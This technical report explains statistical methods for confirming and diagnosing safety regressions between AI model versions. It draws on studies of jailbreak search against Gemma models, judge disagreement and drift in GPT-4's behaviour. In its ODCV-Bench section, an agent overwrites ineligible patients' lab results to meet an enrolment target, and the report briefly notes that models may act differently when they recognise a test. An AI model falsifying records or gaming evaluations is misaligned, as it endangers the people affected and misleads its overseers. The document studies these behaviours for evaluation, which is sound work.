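Here d is the measured drop from the baseline, and k is an allowance, usually half the regression that the evaluator wants to catch. When the total exceeds a limit h, the chart raises an alarm. If nothing has changed, d averages zero and the allowance pulls the total down. After a real regression larger than k, the total tends to climb. The total cannot fall below zero, so a run of good results cannot push it low enough to hide a later regression.

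To catch a 2-point regression in the running example, the evaluator sets k to 1 point. A limit of 2.2 points gives about one false alarm in 400 rounds, the same as a flag with an immediate follow-up at 5%. A hypothetical series might look like this:

| Round | Measured drop (points) | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 + 0.3 − 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0 − 0.8 − 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0 + 1.4 − 1 | 0.4 |
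| 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 + 0.5 − 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0 + 1.6 − 1 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.6 + 1.5 − 1 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 1.6 | 1.1 + 1.6 − 1 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 1.7 + 1.6 − 1 | 2.3 (alarm) |

None of these drops reaches the 5% threshold of 1.645 points, so the two-step rule would never have triggered a follow-up. The total was last at zero in round 4, which suggests that the regression began around round 5. An evaluator can use that estimate when looking for the cause.

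The next table shows the average number of rounds until a regression is confirmed or triggers a chart's alarm. The chart figures are approximate. All three rules produce about one false alarm in 400 rounds.

| True regression | Flag and immediate follow-up | Chart with k = 1, h = 2.2 | Chart with k = 0.5, h = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 63 | 49 | 29 |
| 1 point | 15 | 11 | 9 |
| 2 points | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
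| 4 points | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The charts detect small regressions much sooner than the two-step rule, but large ones slightly later. A chart also needs only one test per round. Even 9 rounds is a long wait when testing is monthly or quarterly, so charts suit weekly or daily testing best.

Constant errors add up on a chart just as real drops do. This caused Zhaohui Wang's monitors to raise false alarms on healthy training runs. Suppose the evaluator compares every round with one stored baseline run, which contributes half of the noise. There is about an 8% chance that this run scored at least 1 point too high. An error of exactly 1 point would set off the first chart after about 18 rounds on average, even though nothing had changed. This is another reason to rerun the baseline every round or average many baseline runs.

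Running several charts at once also requires a correction. Twenty independent charts, each with a limit of 2.2, would together raise a false alarm about every 20 rounds. Raising the limit to 3.7 brings the rate back to one false alarm in 400 rounds, but increases the average time to detect a 2-point regression from 3.0 rounds to about 4.5.

### Intervals that stay valid however often one looks

Checking a result repeatedly while adding prompts to a test is another form of multiple testing. An ordinary 5% test is valid for one look at a sample of fixed size. If an evaluator looks after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant result, the false alarm rate of a two-sided test rises to about 19%. With unlimited looks, it approaches 100%.

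A confidence sequence gives a new interval after every observation. With 95% probability, all of the intervals contain the true value, however long the test runs, so the evaluator can stop whenever the answer is clear enough.

An evaluator can construct such a sequence by imagining a gambler who bets against each possible value of the true drop. The bets against a value are fair if that value is correct, and the gambler can never go into debt. If the value is correct, the gambler's money has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching twenty times the starting amount, by a theorem of Jean Ville. The evaluator rules out a value once the bets against it reach that threshold, and the interval contains the values that remain.

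With roughly normal data, a standard confidence sequence is about 1.5 times as wide as an ordinary 95% interval, even at the sample size the evaluator tuned it for. Matching the ordinary interval's width takes about 2.4 times as many prompts. If the evaluator will look at the results only once, the ordinary interval is better.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* applies the idea to deployed systems. Its monitor calculates an upper limit on the error rate before deployment and keeps updating a lower limit on the average error rate since deployment. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus a tolerance. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most the sum of the allowed chances that each limit is wrong.

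That monitor averages over the whole period since deployment, so a long good record delays the alarm. After 50 rounds without a regression, a 2-point regression has to last another 50 rounds before the average drop reaches 1 point. A CUSUM chart avoids this delay because its total cannot fall below zero. However, any chart with a fixed limit will eventually raise a false alarm, so the CUSUM chart does not offer the same guarantee as the monitor. An evaluator who expects to monitor a service for years will probably prefer the faster chart and accept an occasional false alarm.

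### DISCERN and the cost of correct answers

Checking results often requires people to supply the correct answers, called labels. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) describes DISCERN, a procedure that reduces this work. It runs the old and new models on the same live inputs and looks for those on which their predictions differ. When the predictions match, both models are right or both are wrong, so a label would not help determine which is better.

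The procedure has two stages:

1. Without any labels, it estimates how often the models disagree. The difference in their error rates cannot exceed the disagreement rate. If the disagreement rate is reliably below the tolerated drop, DISCERN certifies the update as safe.
2. Otherwise, it requests labels for a random sample of the disagreements. If it samples a disagreement with a probability of one in four, it counts the result four times to make up for the ones it skipped. A confidence sequence for the drop then leads to a verdict of "safe" when the whole interval is below the tolerance, or "regression" when the whole interval is above zero.

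At the 95% level, the chance that DISCERN ever issues a false verdict about an update is at most 5%, no matter when the evaluator stops. An AI judge can pick which disagreements to label, and a misleading judge can waste labels but can't invalidate the guarantee. The choice must not depend on the correct answer, however, so the guarantee fails if a company labels an input because a user complained about the result. The guarantee also assumes that the inputs keep coming from the same distribution.

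Balachandran tested DISCERN mainly on 715 pairs of small classifiers for text, documents and images, replaying the data for each pair six times.

| Measure in the main test | Result |
|---|---|
| Confidence sequence ever excluded the true drop | 1 of 4,290 replays (0.02%) |
| Regressions of at least 2 points detected within 5,000 inputs | 651 of 660 replays (98.6%) |
| False alarms when the new model was no worse | 0 of 2,406 replays |
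| Typical number of inputs before a regression alarm | 964 |

These error rates are excellent, but replays of the same pair are not independent, so the zero in the table is weaker evidence than it appears. The 0.02% error rate is far below the permitted 5%, so the intervals were wider than necessary.

These rates come from the classifiers, although the abstract mentions fine-tuned language models in the same sentence. For 70 pairs of language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the sequence excluded the true drop in 3 of 140 replays, about 2%, which is still within the guarantee. It detected about 92% of the larger regressions, and there were no false alarms among these pairs either.

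With a tolerance of 1 point, 56% of the harmless updates needed no labels. When the models disagreed on more than 1% of inputs, DISCERN typically needed 327 labels to certify a harmless update, compared with 2,906 when the evaluator labelled every input. In theory, the share of those labels that DISCERN needs rises in proportion to the disagreement rate, so it needs about a tenth of them if two models disagree on 10% of inputs.

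DISCERN is unsuitable for many safety evaluations because the score must depend only on the prediction and the correct answer, as it does when a model chooses a category or an option. Balachandran excludes open-ended answers scored by a judge. Two models rarely write exactly the same free text, so they would disagree on almost every prompt and DISCERN would save little. A judge can also score identical answers differently. An evaluator could use DISCERN to test a filter that labels messages as allowed or forbidden, but not to assess the quality of a chatbot's refusals.

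### Tracking 189 model endpoints every hour

When a provider can change a model without notice, an evaluator can use a cheap check to decide when to run the full suite. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tracked 189 endpoints (addresses through which customers use a model) from 10 providers for over four months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and requested one token of output. They recorded the log probabilities of the top candidates for that token, which measure how likely the model was to produce each one.

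These values fluctuate even when the model is unchanged, so the researchers averaged them over 24 hourly samples and compared the result with the average of the adjacent 24. They flagged a change if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint and also exceeded 1.0 in absolute terms. The second condition filters out changes that stand out only because an endpoint is usually very stable.

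The tracking needed a high threshold because it added up to 42.8 years of hourly checks, or about 375,000 comparisons. A 5% test would have produced nearly 19,000 false flags. If the differences followed a normal distribution, a threshold of 5 standard deviations would have been enough to make even one false flag unlikely. The researchers used 12 because real fluctuations include occasional large jumps, and they had no record of true changes with which to calibrate a lower threshold.

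They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them in open-weight models. Two of the providers they contacted declined to give details and two did not reply, so nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 37 were real. The number of changes missed is also unknown. In a separate laboratory test on 290 modified versions of five small models, the method distinguished changed models from unchanged ones slightly better than a set of 100 algebra questions did. It cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint, compared with $332 for the questions.

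Such a flag means something has changed, but the change may be harmless. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the way the service converted tokens to text seemed to have changed. The evaluator should respond by running the safety suite and also keep the regular schedule. The method works only if the provider returns log probabilities, as 23% of the reachable endpoints on one large marketplace did. It can also miss changes that don't affect the first token.

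The rule is also insensitive to gradual change, because it compares each day only with the day next to it. If a model drifts a little every day for a month, every difference is small, and the recent average shifts along with the model. Chauvin and colleagues suggest CUSUM charts as an alternative to explore. Such a chart would detect gradual drift only if it compared each day with a fixed starting period.

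### When small regressions add up across releases

The same weakness affects an evaluator who compares each new version only with the last one. Suppose eight successive releases are each 0.5 points worse than the one before. A flag with an immediate follow-up confirms a 0.5-point regression only 1.6% of the time. There is an 88% chance that all eight pass without a confirmed flag, even though the last is 4 points worse than the original.

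| Release | True drop from the original | Chance of a confirmed flag against the previous release | Chance of a confirmed flag against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 points | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 1 point | 1.6% | 7% |
| 4 | 2 points | 1.6% | 41% |
| 6 | 3 points | 1.6% | 83% |
| 8 | 4 points | 1.6% | 98% |

Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep. A regulator may approve a new drug because it is not much worse than the current one, and that drug then becomes the standard for the next. After several approvals, the latest drug can be far worse than the first. Balachandran recounts how Feng and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to software. They treated each update of a deployed machine-learning system as a statistical test and looked for approval policies that control errors across a series of updates. One of their methods, alpha-investing, starts with a budget of allowed errors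 and increases it after good outcomes.

Balachandran gives the k-th update in a series a share of the error budget proportional to 1/k². With a total of 5%, the first update gets about 3%, the second 0.8% and the twelfth 0.02%. The shares never add up to more than 5%, however many updates follow. Smaller shares require more labels, but the twelfth update needs only a little over twice as many as the first.

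He claims that this rules out bio-creep in the sense that, with 95% probability, no update in the series ever gets a false verdict. But a "safe" verdict with a tolerance of 1 point means only that the new model is less than 1 point worse than the one it replaces. Twelve updates that each lose 0.9 points could all get correct "safe" verdicts, and the last model would be 10.8 points worse than the original. Controlling false verdicts guards against accepting larger losses by mistake, but it does not limit the total of the small losses that the tolerance permits.

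The remedy is to compare every release with a fixed reference version as well as with its predecessor. Comparing with the predecessor helps identify which update caused a sudden drop, and the fixed reference limits the total decline across releases. In the example, comparing with the fixed reference gives a 41% chance of confirming the decline at the fourth release and a 98% chance at the eighth. The risk monitor described earlier already has this protection, because its alarm always uses the error rate before deployment as the baseline.

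Comparisons with a fixed reference become somewhat less precise as the versions grow apart, because more prompts flip. If the flip rate between the original and the eighth release is 20% instead of 10%, the chance of confirming the 4-point drop falls from 98% to 78%. As with any baseline, the evaluator also has to keep the reference version available or store several runs of it.

An evaluator with scores for a series of releases can also fit a straight line through them. After the fourth release in the example, testing the slope at the 5% level would detect the decline 72% of the time, compared with 64% for testing the latest release against the original at the same level. The slope test uses the scores of all five versions, but it helps only if the decline is fairly steady.

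After a release brings a real improvement, the old reference becomes too lenient. If one release gains 3 points and the next loses 2, the second still scores above the original reference, so the comparison misses the loss. The evaluator can move the reference up to the improved version, but should first confirm the gain and then measure the new reference in fresh runs, because a version chosen for its high score probably scored high partly by luck. Moving the reference down after an accepted regression would let losses accumulate again.

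## Checking whether a repeated drop comes from the system or from the test

Follow-up tests and stricter thresholds guard against chance, but not against an error that every test shares. If the judge has become stricter since it scored the baseline, the drop will reappear in the follow-up as reliably as a real regression would.

In the running example, suppose a fault in the test lowers the current version's score by 2 points even though the system is no worse. The flag and follow-up together would then confirm a regression in 41% of cases, the same rate as for a real 2-point drop, instead of the 0.25% expected with no fault and no regression. A follow-up of 4,000 prompts raises the 41% to 63%, because extra prompts reduce the noise but not the 2-point error.

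After confirming a flag, the evaluator therefore has to look for the cause. The table lists six checks in a sensible order.

| Check | Result that points to the test | Result that points to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Run the old version again now, in the same harness | It scores lower than it did originally | It scores as well as it did originally |
| Rescore the old version's stored answers with the current judge | The score falls | The score stays the same |
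| Score both versions' answers with a second judge | The second judge finds no drop | The second judge finds a similar drop |
| Read the answers that flipped | Many new failures are scoring mistakes | The new failures are real |
| Vary the prompts | Only the original wording or type of question shows the drop | Other wordings and types show it too |
| Compare the recorded reasoning settings and model versions | They differ from what the evaluator meant to compare | They match |

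Each result in the right-hand column rules out only one kind of fault, so the evaluator needs several of them before blaming the system.

### Running the old version again and rescoring its answers

Suppose the old version scored 90% some months ago and the current version has now scored 88% twice. The evaluator reruns the old version today with the same harness and judge used for the current version. If the old version scores about 90%, the two versions score differently under identical conditions. If it scores about 88%, something in the test or the servers has changed, and the current version is no worse than the old one. The difference between two runs of the same version has a standard error of about 0.9 points in the running example, so a result near 89% would be ambiguous, and the evaluator would need more prompts. An evaluator who reran the baseline to keep the two tests independent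 has already done this check.

To help find out what changed, the evaluator can have the current judge rescore the answers that the old version wrote for the original baseline. Because these answers are fixed, only the judge can change the score. With a judge as consistent as Kaplan's classifier, the standard error on 1,000 stored answers is only 0.4 points. If the stored answers now score 88%, the judge or its instructions have become stricter. If they still score 90% but the old version's new answers score 88%, the answers have changed, perhaps because of new serving software or a shorter limit on answer length.

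If the provider has withdrawn the old version, the evaluator can only rescore saved answers, if there are any. Neither check can detect a test that hasn't changed but works differently on the two versions.

### A second judge and the apparent regression in Gemma 3

Kaplan argues that a judge's blind spots, like its general strictness, cancel out when two versions are compared, unless the change in behaviour falls entirely within those blind spots. The greater danger is a judge that reacts to a harmless difference between the versions, such as longer answers with fewer warnings. A second judge, preferably from a different model family, can expose this by scoring the same answers from both versions. A similar drop in the second judge's scores supports the original result, even if that judge is stricter overall and gives, for example, 85% and 83% where the original gave 90% and 88%.

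*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) shows how much results can depend on the judge. Mitra used a search program to evolve jailbreaks separately against each of four generations of Google's open Gemma models. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model judged whether each response was a refusal and whether it was harmful. Attacks produced harmful answers 19.0% of the time for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4, so safety appeared to get worse and then recover.

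Mitra ran the search three times per model with different random seeds. All three results for Gemma 3 (32.9% to 35.2%) were higher than all three for Gemma 2 (9.7% to 30.6%), but three seeds per model are too few to establish significance, however large the gap. There are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, and two of them separate the groups completely, so the two-sided p-value cannot be lower than 2/20, or 10%. With four seeds per model, complete separation would give a p-value of 2.9%. The first version of the paper, from June 2026, gave p-values of about 3%, which Mitra later traced to a programming error.

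A simpler experiment in the same paper provides stronger evidence against chance. Mitra sent each model 400 harmful requests once, without any evolved attack. The judge labelled 5.2% of Gemma 2's answers harmful (about 21) and 11.3% of Gemma 3's (about 45). Even if no request drew a harmful answer from both models, the McNemar test gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.2%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the rise, and the main remaining doubt is the judge's accuracy.

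To check the judge, Mitra had a Llama model with 70 billion parameters score 52 of the responses again. The two judges agreed on refusals 96% of the time, but the larger one confirmed only 34 of the 46 responses that the smaller one had called harmful. Their kappa for harmfulness was 0.15. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

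Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance would produce. The reported counts imply that the judges agreed on about 71% of responses. Judges with the same overall strictness but unrelated verdicts would have agreed on about 66%. Kappa is so low partly because Mitra picked responses that the smaller judge had scored highly. Almost all of those responses were in one category, which makes a high kappa hard to reach.

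A poor judge does not by itself explain a difference between versions. If the larger judge confirmed 74% of the harmful labels for both generations, the rise from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 would shrink from 14.7 points to about 11. Ignoring harmful answers that the smaller judge missed, the rise would disappear only if the confirmation rate for Gemma 3 were little more than half the rate for Gemma 2. That seems unlikely, but 52 responses are too few to compare the two rates.

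Changing the definition of a failure also changed the results. The June version of the paper counted every response that was not a refusal, even if it was harmless, while the November 2026 revision counts only harmful responses. Gemma 3 does worst under both definitions, which supports the claim that the regression is real. For copyright requests, however, the older definition gave a 100% success rate in every generation, while the newer one gives 34% for Gemma 2 and 16% for Gemma 3. Mitra suspects that adding image input to Gemma 3 disrupted its safety training, but cannot rule out other causes, such as different training data or greater capabilities for the search to exploit.

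### Reading the answers that flipped

Of the 100 flips in the running example (60 new failures and 40 new passes), about 80 come from answers that vary from run to run, so the evaluator should not expect to find a cause for each one. It helps to rerun the flipped prompts several times on both versions and start by reading the answers to prompts whose pass rates differ most between versions. The person reading the answers should not know which version produced each one.

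The reader also has to check the flips in both directions. If the judge is wrong about 10% of the flips in each direction, correcting them all leaves 54 new failures and 36 new passes, a drop of 1.8 points. Correcting only the new failures leaves 54 and 40, which understates the drop as 1.4 points. If most of the new failures are misread refusals or answers that the harness cut short, the test caused the drop. If they are real but concentrated in one kind of request, the system has become worse at that kind of request, and the overall score describes the change badly.

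Looking closely at the answers can change a result substantially, as a comparison of two versions of GPT-4 shows. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave 50 easy programming problems to the March and June 2023 versions and sent the answers to an automatic grader. The share that ran and passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the grader from running it. When the researchers removed the extra text, the share instead rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

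The code had therefore improved, but the June version was worse at following the prompt's instruction to return only code. This was a regression for a company whose software ran the answers directly, but it also made the test a faulty measure of whether the model could still program.

### Varying the prompts: GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In the same study's best-known result, GPT-4's accuracy at telling primes from composite numbers fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. A follow-up on new numbers would almost certainly have confirmed the drop, because a gap of 33 points on 1,000 numbers is far larger than noise.

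The first version of the paper tested GPT-4 on 500 numbers, all of them prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, the figures that Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". A model that always gives the same answer is right half the time on an equal mix, so there was no evidence that either version could test for primes. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that nothing in the original paper showed a loss of capability.

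Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own, which is where the 84% and 51% come from.

| Share answered correctly | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Composite numbers | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The March version did much better on these composites than on Narayanan and Kapoor's, probably because theirs were harder: they had excluded every number with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which end in an even digit or a 5. A model that checked the last digit and otherwise guessed "prime" would get close to the March score. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that all the versions were equally bad therefore seems right for hard composites but too strong for ordinary ones.

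The drop also depended on an instruction in the prompt to think step by step. The March version wrote out steps, in answers that averaged 638 characters, while the June version wrote none and answered in about 4 characters. Without the instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so the gap shrank from 33 points to 9. Most of the drop therefore came from a change in how the model responded to that instruction. Researchers disagree about whether the March version's steps were real reasoning. Chen and colleagues read eight of its answers and judged the logic mostly sound, while Narayanan and Kapoor found that it usually listed the possible divisors without dividing by them.

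The distinction between capability and behaviour is less reassuring for a safety suite, because a model that gives harmful answers to only one common wording still gives them to users who phrase their requests that way. Varying the wording shows how far the regression extends. A drop that appears under only one unusual wording may matter little.

A suite that contains only harmful requests has the same weakness as the test that contained only primes, because it cannot distinguish a model that recognises harm from one that refuses everything. If the evaluator adds harmless requests and finds that the baseline refused many of those too, part of the drop comes from the model refusing less in general. More harmful answers still reach users, but that part of the drop is not caused by the model becoming worse at recognising harm.

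### Recording the reasoning setting and the exact version

A constant test condition can consistently hide a real regression, just as it can consistently produce a false one. Kaplan trained versions of Qwen on medical advice with different shares of harmful answers and tested each version with reasoning on and off. The table shows each version's drop on self-interest, compared with a version trained only on correct advice, and the share of medical questions that each version answered with harmful advice.

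| Harmful share of training data | Drop, reasoning on | Drop, reasoning off | Harmful medical advice, reasoning on | Harmful medical advice, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | 4.7 points | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | 0.9 points | 15.0 points | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | 1.2 points | 30.4 points | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | 8.7 points | 36.1 points | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | 12.1 points | 42.9 points | 7% | 54% |

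With reasoning on, Kaplan detected no drop on self-interest at harmful shares up to 75%. Repeating the test with reasoning on would have missed the drop that appeared with reasoning off. A second version trained with another random seed also showed no detectable drop, and neither did scores from a second judge that rated the answers from 1 to 7. At 75%, the 90% interval lay within 3 points of zero, so an evaluator with a 3-point margin would have declared no regression. That verdict would have been correct for the model with reasoning on but badly wrong for the same model with reasoning off.

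A little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate experiment on the 75% version, the drop was 21 points without reasoning and 5 points with up to 256 tokens of it. This may be because the training examples contained no reasoning and so mainly changed the model's direct answers, or because reasoning lets the original safety training take effect again. The lack of room near 100% also contributes, but Kaplan notes that it could not hide a 30-point drop.

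Kaplan recommends testing reasoning models both ways, because operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save time and money. The evaluator should also record what the harness does when a model runs out of tokens before answering. In his main experiments, Kaplan discarded those attempts and asked again. When he cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, a drop of about 4 points became detectable in the 75% version.

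An exact version identifier does not fully describe what the evaluator tested, because the service around the model can change. According to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with undisclosed restrictions on some requests about language-model research and withdrew them two days later, on June 10, 2026. Someone who tested Fable 5 on those requests on June 9 and June 11 could have measured a change in the service's filters while the model stayed the same. Anthropic had also planned to pass some questions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less powerful model. The record should therefore include the version identifier, the date and any notice that the service blocked or redirected a request.

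Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and none of these checks can rule that out.

### What Anthropic found when Claude's answers got worse

Anthropic has published two investigations of complaints about Claude, in September 2025 and April 2026. Each time, it found three separate causes.

| Introduced | Change | Effect | Fixed or withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 5, 2025 | Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Worse answers, often for several messages in a row | From September 4 |
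| August 25, 2025 | A wrong setting on one type of server | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and syntax errors in code | September 2 |
| August 25 or 26, 2025 | New code for choosing tokens, which triggered a compiler bug | The most probable token sometimes disappeared from the choices | September 4 to 12 |
| March 4, 2026 | Lower default reasoning effort in Claude Code | Answers that users found less intelligent | April 7 |
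| March 26, 2026 | A faulty change to sessions resumed after an hour's pause | Claude kept losing its earlier reasoning | April 10 |
| April 16, 2026 | An instruction to keep answers short | Worse code | April 20 |

In 2025, the faults were in the servers and software that ran the models. Anthropic had relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The routing fault was especially hard to detect by testing. When it affected 0.8% of requests, only about 8 of 1,000 test prompts would have reached the wrong servers. Even if all 8 had failed, the score would have fallen by less than 1 point. Yet about 30% of Claude Code users active during the period had at least one message sent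 to the wrong type of server.

The compiler bug shows why the most recent change may not be the underlying cause. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a related problem, which happened to hide the bug. They removed the workaround in August because they believed their new code had fixed the cause. Withdrawing the new code stopped the symptoms, but finding the fault took a separate investigation.

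Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that better distinguish working from broken implementations, and said it would run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. It also added a test for unexpected characters, replaced the faulty calculation with an exact one, and promised better tools for investigating complaints.

The problems of 2026 arose mainly in the products built around the models, and Anthropic's evaluations again failed to reproduce them at first. The lower reasoning effort was a partial exception, since internal tests had shown slightly worse results. Anthropic misjudged how much this drop would matter to users and accepted it in exchange for faster answers until they objected.

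The lost reasoning was a real bug that testing missed. It occurred only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a suite that runs each question in a new session would never have triggered it. Two unrelated internal changes also hid it from most of the staff who might have noticed it. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and engineers needed more than a week to find it.

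The original evaluations were too narrow to catch the effect of the short-answer instruction. Anthropic traced the drop by ablation, removing one line of the system prompt at a time and rerunning the tests. Ablation is a good way to trace a confirmed regression when several things have changed at once, though it can miss changes that do harm only in combination. Anthropic says the instruction hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes.

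The company now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue the ablations. It will give changes that might make the model less capable a longer trial period and release them gradually. More staff will use the public version of Claude Code, which should make internal experiments less likely to hide faults that customers see.

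## Deciding what to do at each stage of a flag

After a flag, someone has to decide whether to release the version, hold it back or withdraw it. The decision depends on how likely the regression is to be real and on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

### The probability that a flag is real

Bayes' rule combines how common regressions are with how strongly a test result indicates one. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that the version is worse divided by the probability that it is not. In the running example, suppose 10% of updates are 2 points worse than the baseline and the rest are unchanged.

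1. Calculate the odds before any test: 10/90 = 0.11.
2. Divide the chance of a flag for a real regression by its chance for an unchanged system: 64/5 = 12.8.
3. Multiply the two: 0.11 × 12.8 = 1.42.
4. Convert the result to a probability: 1.42/(1 + 1.42) = 59%.
5. Repeat the calculation for the follow-up, starting from odds of 1.42.

If a follow-up of the same size also crosses the 5% threshold, the odds of a real regression are multiplied by 12.8 again, reaching 18.2 to 1, or a probability of 95%. If it doesn't, the odds are multiplied by 36/95 = 0.38 instead, because 36% of real regressions and 95% of unchanged systems don't cross the threshold. The probability then falls to 35%, still well above the 10% before any test.

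The probability that an unresolved flag reflects a real regression stays at 59% if the follow-up is missing for reasons unrelated to the regression. It rose to 78% in the earlier example where developers quickly patched many of the worse versions.

A larger follow-up makes an unconfirmed flag much more reassuring.

| Prompts in the follow-up | Probability if confirmed | Probability if unconfirmed |
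|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 35% |
| 2,141 | 96% | 13% |
| 4,000 | 97% | 1% |

The 59% is an average over all preliminary flags, and the size of the measured drop gives a more precise probability for each one. With a standard error of 1 point, a measured drop of d points multiplies the odds of a 2-point regression by e^(2d − 2). A drop of 1.7 points, which barely crosses the threshold, gives a probability of 31%, and a drop of 3 points gives 86%. These probabilities are approximate because they assume that every real regression is exactly 2 points, while in practice the sizes vary.

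### How common regressions are

The share of updates that are real regressions strongly affects the result, and evaluators seldom know it.

| Share of updates that are worse | No flag | Preliminary flag | Confirmed | Unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 11% | 62% | 5% |
| 10% | 4% | 59% | 95% | 35% |
| 22% | 10% | 79% | 98% | 58% |
| 44% | 23% | 91% | 99% | 80% |

The last two rows come from two readings of the same study, *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025). It introduces ODCV-Bench, a set of 40 simulated work tasks that give an AI agent an incentive to break a rule in order to reach a performance target. In one task, the agent has to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but finds only 30. A Minimax model overwrote the lab results of the 25 ineligible patients so that they would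 qualify.

Each task came in two wordings, which gave up to 80 runs per model, and a panel of AI judges scored the runs. The researchers compared nine models with their predecessors and found that the violation rate rose for four and fell for five.

| Model family | Old rate | New rate | Change (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok (4.1 to 4.20) | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 | 11.3 to 34.8 |
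| GPT (5.1 to 5.5) | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 | 4.9 to 26.2 |
| Qwen, smaller model | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 | −11.8 to 21.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 | −11.2 to 15.0 |

Four of the nine comparisons (44%) show a raw increase, but chance alone would produce about as many if none of the models had changed. Li and colleagues treat only the Grok and GPT increases as larger than noise. The Grok result would easily remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for nine comparisons, while the GPT result is borderline.

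Even these two increases are preliminary flags under this report's definition. The researchers ran each prompt once per model, at temperature zero, and did not repeat the comparison on new tasks. They calculated their intervals without allowing for errors in the judges' scores, which no person checked. Counting only these two increases gives a rate of 22%, but with nine pairs the 95% interval runs from 3% to 60%.

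An evaluator who used 44% as the starting rate would still put the probability that an unconfirmed flag is a real regression at about 80%, so a follow-up that failed to confirm the flag would hardly matter. The ODCV-Bench pairs are also a poor guide to routine updates, because they are successive generations of models, sometimes of different sizes, and the benchmark is too small to detect a 2-point change.

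The evaluator's own record gives a better estimate of the rate of real regressions. If the test flags 64% of real regressions and 5% of unchanged systems, the share of updates that cause real regressions is roughly (share flagged − 5%)/59%. For example, 11 flags in 100 updates give an estimate of 10%, but they are compatible with any rate from about 1% to 23%. An evaluator should therefore check whether the decision would change within that range.

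### When the probability is high enough to act

Let p be the probability that the regression is real. Acting on a false flag has a cost F, such as the cost of delaying a good release. Failing to act on a real regression has a cost M, the harm that the action would have prevented. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of not acting is p × M. Acting is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M)

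If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the evaluator should act when the probability of a real regression is above 50%. If a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

At a starting rate of 10%, an unflagged version has a 4% chance of being worse, so the evaluator can release it. After a preliminary flag, the chance is 59%, which is high enough to hold the version. If a follow-up with only 1,000 prompts doesn't confirm the flag, the chance is still 35%, far above the 9% threshold for action. The evaluator would therefore hold the version whatever that follow-up showed. The follow-up needs about 2,500 prompts to bring the chance for an unconfirmed flag below 9%.

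The 9% threshold also suggests flagging smaller drops on the first test. If 10% of updates are real regressions, the probability of a regression passes 9% once the measured drop exceeds about 0.95 points, well below the 1.6 points required by the 5% test. However, flagging at 0.95 points would flag 17% of unchanged systems. If more than about 21% of updates were real regressions, even unflagged versions would have an average regression probability above 9%, and the evaluator would need a larger first test.

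### Matching the action to the evidence

F and M depend on the action being considered, so the same flag can justify some actions and not others. The cost ratios in the next table are invented, and the last column assumes a 10% starting rate.

| Action | F compared with M | Act above | First justified by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run more tests | 1 to 20 | 5% | Preliminary flag |
| Hold a release or limit access for a few days | 1 to 10 | 9% | Preliminary flag |
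| Return users to the old version | 1 to 1 | 50% | Preliminary flag, narrowly |
| Cancel the release and retrain the model | 2 to 1 | 67% | Confirmed flag |
| Announce that the version is less safe | 4 to 1 | 80% | Confirmed flag |

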